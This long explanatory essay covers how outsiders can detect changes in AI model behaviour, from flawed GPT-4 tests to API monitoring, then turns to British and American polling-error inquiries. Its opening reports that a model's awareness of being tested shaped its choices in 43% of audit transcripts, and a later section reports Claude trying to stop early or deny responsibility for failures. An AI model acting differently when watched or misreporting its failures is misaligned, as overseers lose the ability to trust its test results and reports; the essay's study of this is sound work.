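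Anthropic has published a measure of how often awareness of being tested seems to affect the behaviour of its newest model, Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined the model's internal states in each transcript of the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored whether this awareness had shaped "a substantive choice". According to cheema, 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

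The 43% is based on a judge's interpretation of what influenced the model, so the size and direction of the effect remain unknown. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers could estimate the effect directly by rerunning a sample of those transcripts from just before the choice. They would suppress awareness in half of the runs and subtract an equally strong random vector in the other half.

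## What outside researchers can establish

In 2023, many GPT-4 users became convinced that the model, then OpenAI's most capable, was getting worse. That July, three outside researchers published a comparison of its March and June versions that seemed to confirm this (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*). In their most alarming result, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version only 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

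The figures were accurate, but a flaw in the test led many readers to conclude that GPT-4 had lost much of its mathematical ability.

### A test in which the answer was always yes

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) would score 0%, although neither can tell the two apart. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

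Chen and colleagues included 500 composite numbers in a later version of their paper, from October 2023. Their counts show how much the choice of numbers mattered.

| GPT-4 version | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 composites | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 488 (97.6%) | 352 (70.4%) | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 12 (2.4%) | 499 (99.8%) | 51.1% |

A test with only composite numbers would have shown a gain of 29 percentage points instead of a loss of 95. On the mixed test, GPT-4's score still fell, to about what guessing would give.

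Narayanan and Kapoor still maintained that both versions were equally bad at the task. The two teams disagreed partly because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a prime factor below 30 and 67% are even or end in 5. Someone who called those even numbers and numbers ending in 5 composite, and all the rest prime, would score about 84% on the mixed test, the same as the March version.

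The March version's written answers fit this explanation. It correctly classified 16450 as composite because the number is even, and 9175 because it is a multiple of 5, but wrongly classified 4323 as not divisible by 3. The model could probably identify easy composites without being able to test for primes in general.

The June version seems to have stopped making even the easy checks. When prompted to "think step by step", the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote four, only enough for a verdict. Without that instruction, the March version's score fell to 59.6%, while the June version's hardly changed. GPT-4's behaviour had therefore changed, because it no longer followed an instruction that had raised its score. It might still have been able to do the checks with a different prompt, but neither team reported a serious attempt to find out.

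Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version, on 50 easy problems. The June version had started putting its code between the marks that chat windows use to format code, which are not valid Python. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. The gain of nine problems could be chance, but the result rules out a collapse in the code's correctness. The formatting was still a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only and a customer's software might have fed the answer straight into another program.

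Outsiders could correct these mistakes because OpenAI still offered both versions and Chen and colleagues had published their data. Anyone could rerun the test with different numbers.

A similar mistake occurred in April 2026, during the complaints about Claude Code. According to VentureBeat (2026), the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score on the company's test for made-up facts had dropped 15 percentage points, and called the model "nerfed". Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, noticed that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change seemed to come from a single invented fact.

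### Checking whether a service still runs the same model

Researchers can also look for a change without judging whether any answer is right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two services run the same model. The tester sends the same prompts to both services several times. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the services run the same model, answers from different services should match as often as answers from the same one. The test measures:

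difference = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose two 50-token answers from the same service match in 20 places on average, but answers from different services match in only 18. The difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 18) = 4. To see whether chance could produce a difference this large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups at random and recalculates the difference, many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ.

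In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. One such alteration was storing the model's weights less precisely, which saves computing power. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using the weights Meta had published as the reference. Eleven differed from the reference, when chance alone would have produced one or two.

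A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test misses a typical alteration nearly a quarter of the time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to companies that resell access to models such as GPT-5. It cautions that a pass doesn't prove a reseller is supplying the real model, since the test covers only the prompts tried.

Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI don't have the weights of Claude or GPT-5 to use as a reference, so they can only compare a service's current answers with earlier ones, which they must have collected before the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour, the researchers send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when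 nothing has changed, so the researchers compare the averages from one set of 24 requests with those from the next. In trials on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It costs about 14 cents a year for each service, compared with $146 for running Gao and colleagues' test every hour.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The method can't show whether a change came from retraining the model or from new chips or software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which probably meant a superficial change in how the service converted numbers back into text. For the other changes, the researchers had to rely on the providers for an explanation.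 When they asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the replies and searches for prompts at which a model's most likely next tokens are almost tied. At these prompts, even a slight change in the model alters how often it writes each token.

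These monitors would probably have missed several of the failures described earlier. xAI's retired instructions reached only Grok's public account on X, so a monitor of xAI's API would not have detected them. A monitor of Anthropic's API would also have missed the 2026 faults in Claude Code, which did not affect the API. When Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a set of 24 requests would have had only an 18% chance of including at least one that was misrouted.

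### One user's session logs

Users have their own evidence in the records of what a model did for them. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), published during the Claude Code complaints, presents an analysis by Claude of 6,852 sessions from 30 January to 1 April. The findings became widely known after Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted them as a complaint on GitHub.

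In the logs, Claude read 6.6 files for every one it edited until 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The analysis attributed these changes to a reduction in thinking. Claude Code had begun to hide Claude's reasoning in early March, so the analysis estimated the amount of reasoning from the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. Where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, Claude was thinking 67% less by late February.

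Cherny's reply confirmed part of this diagnosis. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, but he accepted that the lower effort setting and adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February, would have affected how much Claude thought.

The dates fit poorly with the three faults that Anthropic later reported, though. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later, before any of those faults existed. The lower effort setting and the deletion bug could explain only the smaller decline that followed, and the length instruction came after the logs end. Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause of the February decline, but it became the default when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, so the logs can't separate its effect from the new model's.

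The user's work may also have affected the figures. The biggest fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, came between the first two weeks of the logs, before any change that Cherny or Anthropic named. The first week covers only a few days, so its ratio may depend heavily on the task. In early March the user also went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects.

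Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. A script detected Claude trying to stop early or deny responsibility for a failure 173 times after 8 March, and never before. But the user seems to have written the script in response to that behaviour, so there may be no earlier detections only because the script wasn't running yet.

The evidence that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy is also thin. Estimated thinking in March was 18% lower outside working hours, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The analysis then cited greater variation between hours, with the highest hourly figure 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before Claude Code hid the reasoning. But the highest figure came from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is again about 2.6.

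Users could have run an experiment to distinguish between some of these explanations without Anthropic's help. Cherny's reply named settings that turned off adaptive thinking and restored high effort. A user could have run the same tasks from the same earlier version of a project, changing each setting alone and then both together. If Claude still edited files without reading them, reduced thinking under the default settings could not have been the whole cause.

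### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can also replay public conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

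Forecasts made by replaying WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a behaviour really occurs 50 times per 100,000 responses, a 2.44-fold error means a forecast of about 20 or 122, and a 1.75-fold error means a forecast of about 29 or 88. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right about half the time.

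OpenAI's graders normally read a model's full written reasoning to check for misaligned behaviour such as deception, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning. When the researchers withheld it from the graders, the average error for these behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

Williams and colleagues could calculate these errors only because they knew the real rates. Someone who used WildChat to test another developer's model would not have those rates, so they could not tell whether the forecast was off by a factor of two or ten. The error could well be larger, because WildChat comes from ChatGPT users and may suit OpenAI's models best. It also consists of ordinary chats, so it is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it works for hours with files and tools. Outsiders can forecast behaviour before release only if the developer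 gives them early access to the model.

### Explanations that outsiders cannot separate

Each kind of evidence that outsiders lack leaves them with explanations they can't tell apart.

| What outsiders usually lack | What they therefore cannot distinguish |
|---|---|
| Training records | New reward signals from new example answers |
| Earlier versions of the model | A model that has got worse from users who have become harder to please |
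| The software and settings that run the model | A retrained model from a fault in the system around it |
| Real traffic | A change in the model from a change in what people ask it |
| Full reasoning text | An instruction the model forgot from one it ignored |
| Internal test results and messages | A test that missed the behaviour from a warning that managers overruled |

A test score can depend heavily on which model answered the questions. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when they were counted as failures. Neither score measures what Fable itself could do on the full set.

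### Why developers restrict access

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish real conversations. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details from the ChatGPT conversations and published only overall rates and comparisons. Giving outside investigators the conversations themselves would be riskier, because a detailed account of someone's illness or job can identify them even without a name.

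Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Cherny said Claude Code hides the reasoning because most people don't look at it and summarizing it takes time. Several people who replied to him suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's output. Token probabilities can also reveal secrets, and Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used them to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's design.

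Outsiders sometimes turn down access because of its terms. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, declined to run its verified tests under that condition.

A developer can instead show confidential material to a reviewer it trusts. Anthropic did this with METR, which reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, so a reviewer who depends on a developer for access can still disagree with it publicly. But METR was assessing an argument about future risk, and an inquiry into a past failure would need different records, such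 as the original test results and the messages about whether to release the model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Both laws mainly cover severe harm, so an update that makes a model flatter users, or a month in which a model writes worse code, would probably not qualify. Neither law requires developers to explain publicly why their tests missed a problem. British polling companies went further after the 2015 general election, when they gave their raw data to an independent inquiry.

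## The British inquiry into the 2015 election polls

The final polls before Britain's general election of 7 May 2015 put the two main parties, the Conservatives and Labour, at an average of 34% each. The Conservatives won by 37.8% to 31.2%. The polls were about right for the smaller parties.

All nine companies in the British Polling Council, the industry's association, made a similar error. Their final polls ranged from a two-point Labour lead to a one-point Conservative lead. Random error would have scattered the polls on both sides of the true figure, so the companies probably shared a fault.

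The council and the Market Research Society announced an inquiry just over twelve hours after voting ended. Patrick Sturgis of the University of Southampton chaired an unpaid panel of nine academics and survey specialists. One member worked for Ipsos MORI, whose polls were under investigation, but no member had been responsible for a poll at that election. The polling companies had no say in how the panel interpreted their data. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) assess eight possible causes of the polling error in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*.

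The polling companies handed over respondents' individual answers from 27 polls, three from each company. Earlier investigators had relied mainly on one company's data, which made it hard to tell that company's faults from the industry's. Six companies also supplied surveys in which they had questioned the same people again after the election. Slow and partial cooperation had delayed a similar US inquiry into the 2008 primary polls.

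### From answers to a forecast

British pollsters used quota sampling, which means that they recruited people until they had enough of each sex, age group and region. They then combined the answers roughly as follows:

estimated share of a party = Σᵢ wᵢtᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢtᵢ

For each respondent i, w is a weight that makes the sample match the population, t is the estimated probability that the person will vote, and v is 1 if the person names the party and 0 otherwise. *An assessment of the causes of the errors*, a later journal article by the same panel (Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues), gives three conditions for this method to work. Within each weighted group, the people in the sample must resemble those not in the sample. The turnout probabilities must be right. And people must vote as they said they would, or their changes must cancel out.

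The panel first reproduced every published estimate to within rounding error and checked the population figures behind the weights, some of which had been wrong in 1992. This ruled out calculation errors, although the panel acknowledged in a footnote that it could not reproduce the effect of one manual adjustment by the company ICM.

The inquiry could easily rule out some explanations. The polls left out voters living abroad, but these made up only 0.2% of the electorate. Even if all of them had voted Conservative, they would have added about 0.3 points to the party's lead. Question order did not seem to matter either. The British Election Study, a long-running academic project, had asked the voting question at different points in its online survey, and the Conservative share stayed the same.

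Another theory was that "lazy Labour" supporters had said they would vote but then stayed at home. To test this, the panel recalculated the pre-election figures using only people who later said they had voted. The results still ranged from a two-point Labour lead to a half-point Conservative lead, so better turnout estimates would not have corrected the polls.

This test relies on people being honest about whether they voted, and some are not. The British Election Study checked its respondents against official records and found that 12% of those who reported voting Labour had not voted, compared with 8% of those who reported voting Conservative. Removing these non-voters raised the Conservative lead by 1.6 points. The difference between the parties could be due to chance, and even if it is real, 1.6 points is only about a quarter of the polls' error.

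### Late swing

Late swing, a last-minute change of mind among voters, is an attractive explanation for pollsters because it means their polls were right at the time. The panel tested this explanation with the surveys that had questioned the same people before and after the election. If late swing had caused the error, these people would have been evenly split before the vote, and the votes they reported afterwards would have shown a clear Conservative lead.

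Five of the six surveys were usable, and the panel weighted them to allow for people who had dropped out. On average, the Conservative lead grew by 1.8 points if each survey counted equally, and by 0.6 points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.6) if larger surveys counted for more. Among people who had answered one of the final polls, the lead shrank by 0.4 points. The panel concluded that late swing could explain about one point at most. That limit is a judgement, since some of these figures are above one. Even a swing of 1.8 points would leave nearly three-quarters of the error unexplained.

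One company, Survation, disagreed, and later presented a poll it had not published as evidence of a late swing. It had conducted the poll by telephone on the afternoon and evening of 6 May, the day before the election, and found the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%. The panel thought this result was more likely due to chance or to the kind of people who happened to answer the phone during those six hours. Survation's online poll, which finished the same day, had the parties tied.

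### Why lying looks like late swing

"Shy Tories" are Conservatives who hide their voting intention from pollsters out of embarrassment. The table shows what an investigator would see in four cases that all end with a Conservative vote.

| What happened | Answer before the election | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The voter changed their mind | Labour | Conservative |
| The voter lied, then told the truth | Labour | Conservative |
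| The voter lied both times | Labour | Labour |
| The voter never took part | None | None |

Changes of mind and lies that people later corrected produce identical data, so the surveys before and after the election can't distinguish them. But the answers hardly shifted overall, so the two together can't have caused more than a small part of the error.

Postal voters who had already voted when a pollster first questioned them could help to distinguish a late swing from false answers given out of embarrassment. They could no longer change their vote, so anyone who reported a Labour vote before election day and a Conservative one afterwards must have given a false answer, deliberately or by mistake. The panel did not report this comparison. Repeated interviews would also help, because a late swing should appear only in the last days, while embarrassment would probably affect answers throughout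 the campaign.

The polls seem to have underestimated the Conservatives' lead most in regions where the party was strong, although Conservatives should be most embarrassed to admit their vote where they are surrounded by Labour voters. *The Twilight of the Polls* (Prosser and Mellon, 2018) reports no evidence of shy Tories in the geographical pattern of answers, the experiment on question order or the likely votes of people who would not state a preference.

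Detecting people who lied both times requires a different survey. Two large academic studies, the British Election Study's face-to-face survey and the British Social Attitudes survey, questioned people at home in the months after the election. Both put the Conservative vote slightly above its true level. If lying explained the polling error, Conservatives would have had to lie twice to polling companies, often on an anonymous web form, while other Conservatives told the truth to an interviewer in person. People usually hide embarrassing answers more from an interviewer than from a form. The panel could not rule out that Conservatives had lied in this way but thought it unlikely.

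The day before the election, the analyst Matt Singh published an article that asked whether there was a shy Tory factor and predicted that the polls would miss a Conservative victory. One supposed warning sign was that voters preferred the Conservative leader, David Cameron, to Labour's Ed Miliband, even though the parties were level in the polls. But Cameron also had higher ratings than Miliband among people who voted for other parties or did not vote, so he could lead on this measure without anyone lying about their vote. Singh's correct prediction is therefore only weak evidence that shy Tories caused the polling error.

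### The inquiries of 1970 and 1992

Earlier investigators had blamed late swing for much more of the error in polls. When the Conservatives unexpectedly won in June 1970, the political scientists Butler and Pinto-Duschinsky attributed almost the entire polling error to late swing. In a letter to The Times, Lord Poole refused to believe there had been a dramatic swing in the last week. According to *Poole's leaky theory* in The Spectator, the pollsters all agreed there had been one, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

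The dates of the 1970 polls support the pollsters' claim of a late swing. The election was on 18 June. Marplan, Gallup and NOP stopped interviewing between 14 and 16 June, and had Labour ahead by four to nine points. Opinion Research Centre continued until 17 June and was the only company to put the Conservatives in front. One correct late poll is weak evidence, as Survation's 2015 telephone poll shows, but Prosser and Mellon, who reject most claims of late swing, accept that it played a significant role in 1970.

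That diagnosis changed how pollsters worked. Prosser and Mellon write that most British polls before 1970 used random samples, which took time to collect. They say companies switched to quota samples so they could interview closer to the vote. In 1992 pollsters interviewed almost until election day but did worse. Times Higher Education's *Victims of the silent minority* puts that year's error on the Conservative lead at more than eight points.

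The Market Research Society's inquiry into the 1992 polls again blamed late swing, along with poor quotas and a greater tendency among Conservatives to refuse to answer. But late swing was no longer the main explanation. Mortimore, Baines and colleagues put its share of the error at roughly 20% to 33%. The inquiry also defined late swing more broadly than the 2015 inquiry did, because it counted people who said they would vote and then didn't.

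Even this smaller role for late swing was disputed. The Independent reported that an academic study of the 1992 election had found no late swing large enough to explain the result. According to LSE's *Why the UK's pre-election polls got it so wrong*, Roger Jowell and colleagues complained that the inquiry had criticised how companies carried out quota sampling but had not addressed the weakness of the method itself. Most companies kept using some form of quota sampling until 2015.

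### The case against the samples

The panel found little wrong with turnout or stated intentions, which left the samples as the remaining explanation. It admitted that reaching a conclusion only by elimination was "not very satisfactory", and looked for direct evidence.

The best evidence came from the two academic surveys. Both began with randomly chosen addresses and selected one adult at each. Interviewers returned at different times and on different days, and could not replace someone who was out or refused. Just over half of those selected took part. The surveys found Conservative leads of seven and six points, close to the actual lead of 6.6.

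The surveys taken after the vote had an advantage over the polls, because some people may falsely claim afterwards to have backed the winner. But when the polling companies re-interviewed their own respondents after the election, the votes those people reported still didn't show anything like a six-point Conservative lead. The timing of the questions therefore can't explain much of the difference between the surveys and the polls.

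Postal voters provide a further check, perhaps a more useful one than the panel recognised. Four companies asked people whether they had already voted by post, and among those who had, the Conservatives and Labour were tied at 35% each. The British Election Study later found that postal voters had favoured the Conservatives by 45% to 29%. People who have already voted can't change their vote or stay at home, so neither late swing nor turnout can explain a gap in this group. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about a fifth of voters voted by post, but the main remaining explanations are false answers and unrepresentative samples.

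The samples had other faults. Three online companies had recorded exact ages, and their respondents aged 65 and over included too few people over 75 and apparently nobody over 90. This probably did little harm, because the Conservatives led by about the same margin among younger and older pensioners. Almost every company also had too many people who reported voting in the previous election, in 2010, especially among the young, and this may have mattered more.

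The panel used the academic surveys to illustrate how a quick sample can go wrong. It kept only the people interviewers reached at the first call and weighted them by the usual demographic characteristics. In the British Social Attitudes survey, this turned a six-point Conservative lead into an eight-point Labour lead. In the British Election Study, it reduced a seven-point Conservative lead to between one and three points. People who were at home and willing to talk at once were more likely to support Labour than others of the same age and sex. The panel stressed that this illustration was not evidence of what had happened in the polls.

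### How weighting can make a poll worse

Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser, who worked on the British Election Study, proposed a more specific mechanism. People who don't vote also tend not to answer polls, and weighting the sample to match the whole adult population can then do damage. Prosser and Mellon give an invented example with 100 adults:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Vote Conservative | 5 | 30 |
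| Vote Labour | 20 | 10 |
| Do not vote | 25 | 10 |

The Conservatives win this election by 54% to 46%. Suppose a poll reaches every voter and no non-voters. Its raw figures are exactly right, but only 38% of its respondents are young, while the census shows that half of all adults are. The pollster therefore gives the young more weight, and the poll shows Labour winning by 52.5% to 47.5%. The sample already had the right share of young voters, but the weighting made them also represent young people who would not vote.

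The real figures in *Why the polls got it wrong* (Mellon and Prosser, 2015) fit this pattern. In the British Election Study's online panel, whose results resembled the polls, 91.2% of people said they had voted. In the face-to-face survey, 73.3% said so, much nearer the actual turnout of about 66%. The online panel's voters were also younger than the face-to-face survey's, although the two full samples had similar ages.

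Mellon and Prosser (2015) at first suspected both turnout and unrepresentative samples. In July 2015, they reported in *How did the pollsters get the British elections so very wrong* that adjusting for people's likelihood of voting explained about 25% of the gap between their pre-campaign survey and the result. The face-to-face data, which they published in November, included many more non-voters and led them to treat unrepresentative samples as the main explanation.

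### Objections to the verdict

Paul Whiteley of the University of Essex thought the panel had relied on a misleading comparison. In *Why Did the Polls get it wrong in the 2015 General Election*, he pointed to an online survey that questioned people after the election and found the Conservatives ahead by 35.7% to 29.8%, close to the actual lead. He argued that if an online sample could be right after the election, the timing might matter more than the sampling.

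Whiteley's survey would be good evidence of a late swing if the same people had been evenly split beforehand, but he does not give their earlier answers, so his survey may simply have had a better sample. The five surveys in which the panel could compare people's answers before and after the election showed little change.

Whiteley also objected that the face-to-face British Election Study was unrepresentative. Official records showed that 76% of its respondents had voted, about ten points above actual turnout. This makes it a weaker standard for judging the polls, although it was still closer to the result than they were. His complaint that the panel had neglected false claims of voting applies to its preliminary findings of January 2016, but not to the full report, published in March, which examines such claims. Prosser and Mellon reply that false claims of voting were unrelated to which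 party people supported, so the resulting errors cancelled out.

Sturgis and colleagues estimated how much each company's final poll could have varied by chance, and none of the nine ranges included the true Conservative lead. This makes it hard to accept Whiteley's earlier suspicion that 2015 was partly a "rogue result" of the kind chance occasionally produces.

In *Missing Non-Voters and Misweighted Samples*, Mellon and Prosser (2016) ask why the samples failed in 2015 but not in 2010, when the polling companies had hardly changed their methods. They argue that the fault was there all along, but its effect depends on which party appeals to groups with low turnout. They found that it had inflated the Liberal Democrats' share in 2010 and Labour's in 2015. People also notice an error less when the polls predict the right winner. The average error on the two main parties was 3.1 points in 1997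 and 3.3 in 2015, but in 1997 the polls had correctly predicted a Labour landslide.

The verdict is also consistent with one kind of shy Tory. The panel rejected the idea that Conservatives had lied, but a Conservative who considers voting private and declines to take part is missing from the sample, as in the last row of the earlier table. The panel mentioned this possibility only as speculation. According to Prospect, Nick Sparrow of ICM had a similar idea after the 1992 election. He believed that some Conservatives had refused to take part or had answered "don't know", and pointed out that more people in later polls remembered voting Labour in 1992 than Conservative, although the Conservatives had won. But a sample with too many Labour supporters for some other reason would give the same result.

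The finding that the samples were unrepresentative therefore shows where the error arose more firmly than why. The panel doubted that anyone would find a single missing characteristic that could correct it. If Conservatives are less likely to answer simply because they are Conservatives, weighting by age, region or education cannot fully make up for the shortfall.

### Herding and registration

The polls were wrong, and they were also unusually close to one another. With two parties on 34% each, a random sample of 1,000 people typically gives a lead that is off by about 2.6 points by chance. Larger samples vary less, as do polls weighted by how people voted last time, so some agreement was to be expected. The panel investigated whether the polls agreed more than these factors could explain, a pattern known as herding. It can arise when pollsters adjust or withhold results that look out of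 line.

The amount by which the Conservative lead varied between polls fell by half from the early campaign to the day before the election, after allowing for larger samples, but there were too few polls to rule out chance (p = 0.27). When the panel weighted all nine final polls in the same way, the results ranged more widely, from a four-point Labour lead to a two-point Conservative lead, so the companies' own choices of weights had brought their results closer together.

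Five companies made suspicious-looking changes to their methods during the campaign, but these changes explain little of the polls' narrow spread. When the panel reapplied the original methods, the spread grew by less than 10%, and it would have had to double to match the earlier variation. The changes had also moved the polls slightly towards the correct result. The panel did not suspect collusion. A pollster who gets a surprising figure will naturally look for a mistake, and may not look as hard when everybody expects the figure.

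Herding can't explain most of the error, since none of the nine polls came near the true lead even with identical weights. But it helps explain why people were so confident in a wrong result. In one admitted case, quoted by Prosser and Mellon, Survation explained that it had "chickened out" of publishing its telephone poll of 6 May, which showed a six-point Conservative lead.

The panel recommended that companies register each poll with the British Polling Council before starting interviews, stating the method, planned sample size, quotas, weights and dates. Outsiders could then check whether a company had dropped a poll, extended the interviewing or changed the weights after seeing the results, though registration would not prevent herding. Under such a rule, Survation's telephone poll would have been on record before anyone knew its result.

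## American inquiries into the polls of 2016, 2020 and 2024

The British inquiry could only recommend changes, not test them. In the United States, pollsters adopted a remedy that an earlier inquiry had pointed to, and the next presidential election showed how well it worked. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has reported on the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

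### Two causes found after 2016

The national polls of 2016 were accurate. They gave Hillary Clinton a lead of about three points over Donald Trump, and she won the popular vote by two. The state polls mattered more, because Americans elect their president state by state. On average, they got the margin between the candidates wrong by 5.1 points. They showed Clinton ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Trump won all three by less than a point. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, by Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, found good evidence that voters deciding late and a fault in weighting both contributed to the errors.

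The evidence on late decisions came mainly from exit polls. In Wisconsin, the 14% of voters who said they decided in the final week favoured Trump by 29 points, while earlier deciders favoured Clinton by two. That 31-point difference moves the overall lead by 4.3 points. Wisconsin's polls had overstated Clinton's margin by 6.5 points, so late deciders could explain about two-thirds of the error there. In Michigan they could explain only 1.4 points of a 3.5-point error. Both estimates depend on voters correctly remembering when they decided.

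The Pew Research Center also questioned 1,254 voters before and after the election. About 11% reported a vote that didn't match their earlier answer, a normal share, but these people favoured Trump by 16 points. In the four previous elections, such voters had never favoured either side by more than seven points. As in Britain, this kind of survey can't distinguish a late change of mind from an earlier lie.

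Kennedy and colleagues therefore looked for "shy Trump" voters in other ways. In battleground states, polls with live interviewers understated Trump's position by 1.6 points and online polls by 3.2. If voters had been embarrassed to tell an interviewer they supported Trump, the live polls would have understated his position more. In 24 live telephone polls that also covered a Senate race, Trump beat his poll figures by 1.4 points and the Republican Senate candidates beat theirs by 1.3, although voters had much less reason to hide support for the Senate candidates.

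### Weighting by education

College graduates are more likely than others to answer polls. In 2012 this caused little error because the most and least educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, so too many of one group made up for too few of the other. In 2016, support for Hillary Clinton rose steadily with education, so polls with too many graduates overstated her lead.

Suppose that graduates and non-graduates each cast half the votes, and that graduates favour Clinton by 20 points and non-graduates favour Trump by 20, so the race is tied. If graduates make up 60% of a poll's respondents, the poll shows Clinton ahead by 4 points, and weighting each group back to 50% restores the tie. But weighting corrects only each group's share of the sample. If the non-graduates who answer favour Trump by just 10 points, because his strongest supporters hang up, the same poll shows Clinton ahead by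 8 points before weighting and by 5 points after.

Two universities recalculated their 2016 polls with education added to the weights. The University of New Hampshire's poll had given Clinton an 11-point lead in a state she won by 0.4 points, and the new weights produced a tie. Its polling director, Andrew Smith, told PolitiFact that "everything snapped back to being accurate". Michigan State University's poll improved less, with Clinton's lead falling from 17 points to 10 in a state she narrowly lost. Interviewers had done most of that poll before mid-October, so some of the remaining error probably reflects later changes of mind. But voters who decided in the final week account for only 1.4 points, far too little to explain the remaining error.

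Few state pollsters had weighted their samples by education, so this omission was easy to blame. Kennedy and colleagues estimated that 18% of the final polls in Michigan and 27% of those in Wisconsin had adjusted for education. The evidence that adjusting mattered was mixed. Among five online pollsters who all covered the same seven contests, the three who adjusted for education were no more accurate than the two who didn't. Companies that polled by automated calls, which were common in the states, did not share their data.

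The committee also found that polls had not missed the places where Trump was strongest. Counties that he won by at least 40 points held 13% of the population, and supplied 13% of the respondents in Pew's polls and 16% in a CNN poll. However, Kennedy and colleagues left open the possibility that the people who answered in those counties were not typical of their neighbours.

### The remedy in 2020

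State pollsters took the advice to account for education, but their polls did not become more accurate. Of 438 state polls from the last two weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign, 317 disclosed how they had weighted their results, and 292 of those, or 92%, accounted for education. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, whose lead author is the political scientist Joshua Clinton, reports an average error of 4.5 points in national polls, the largest in 40 years, and 5.1 points in state polls. Most of the polls erred in the same direction, and on average they overstated Joe Biden's lead over Trump by 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states.

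Education weighting was clearly not enough. The 2016 diagnosis may still have been right, because the 2020 polls might have been worse without the weighting. In the example above, weighting removes three of the eight points, and the other five come from a separate fault. Some such fault seems to have grown by 2020, because the error in national polls doubled even though they had already adjusted for education more often than state polls in 2016.

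Natalie Jackson, a researcher and former election forecaster, wrote in a 2021 article for the Center for Politics that pollsters did warn that the 2020 polls could be wrong, but usually after listing the corrections they had made since 2016. Many people therefore concluded that the pollsters had fixed the problem.

### Explanations that did not fit

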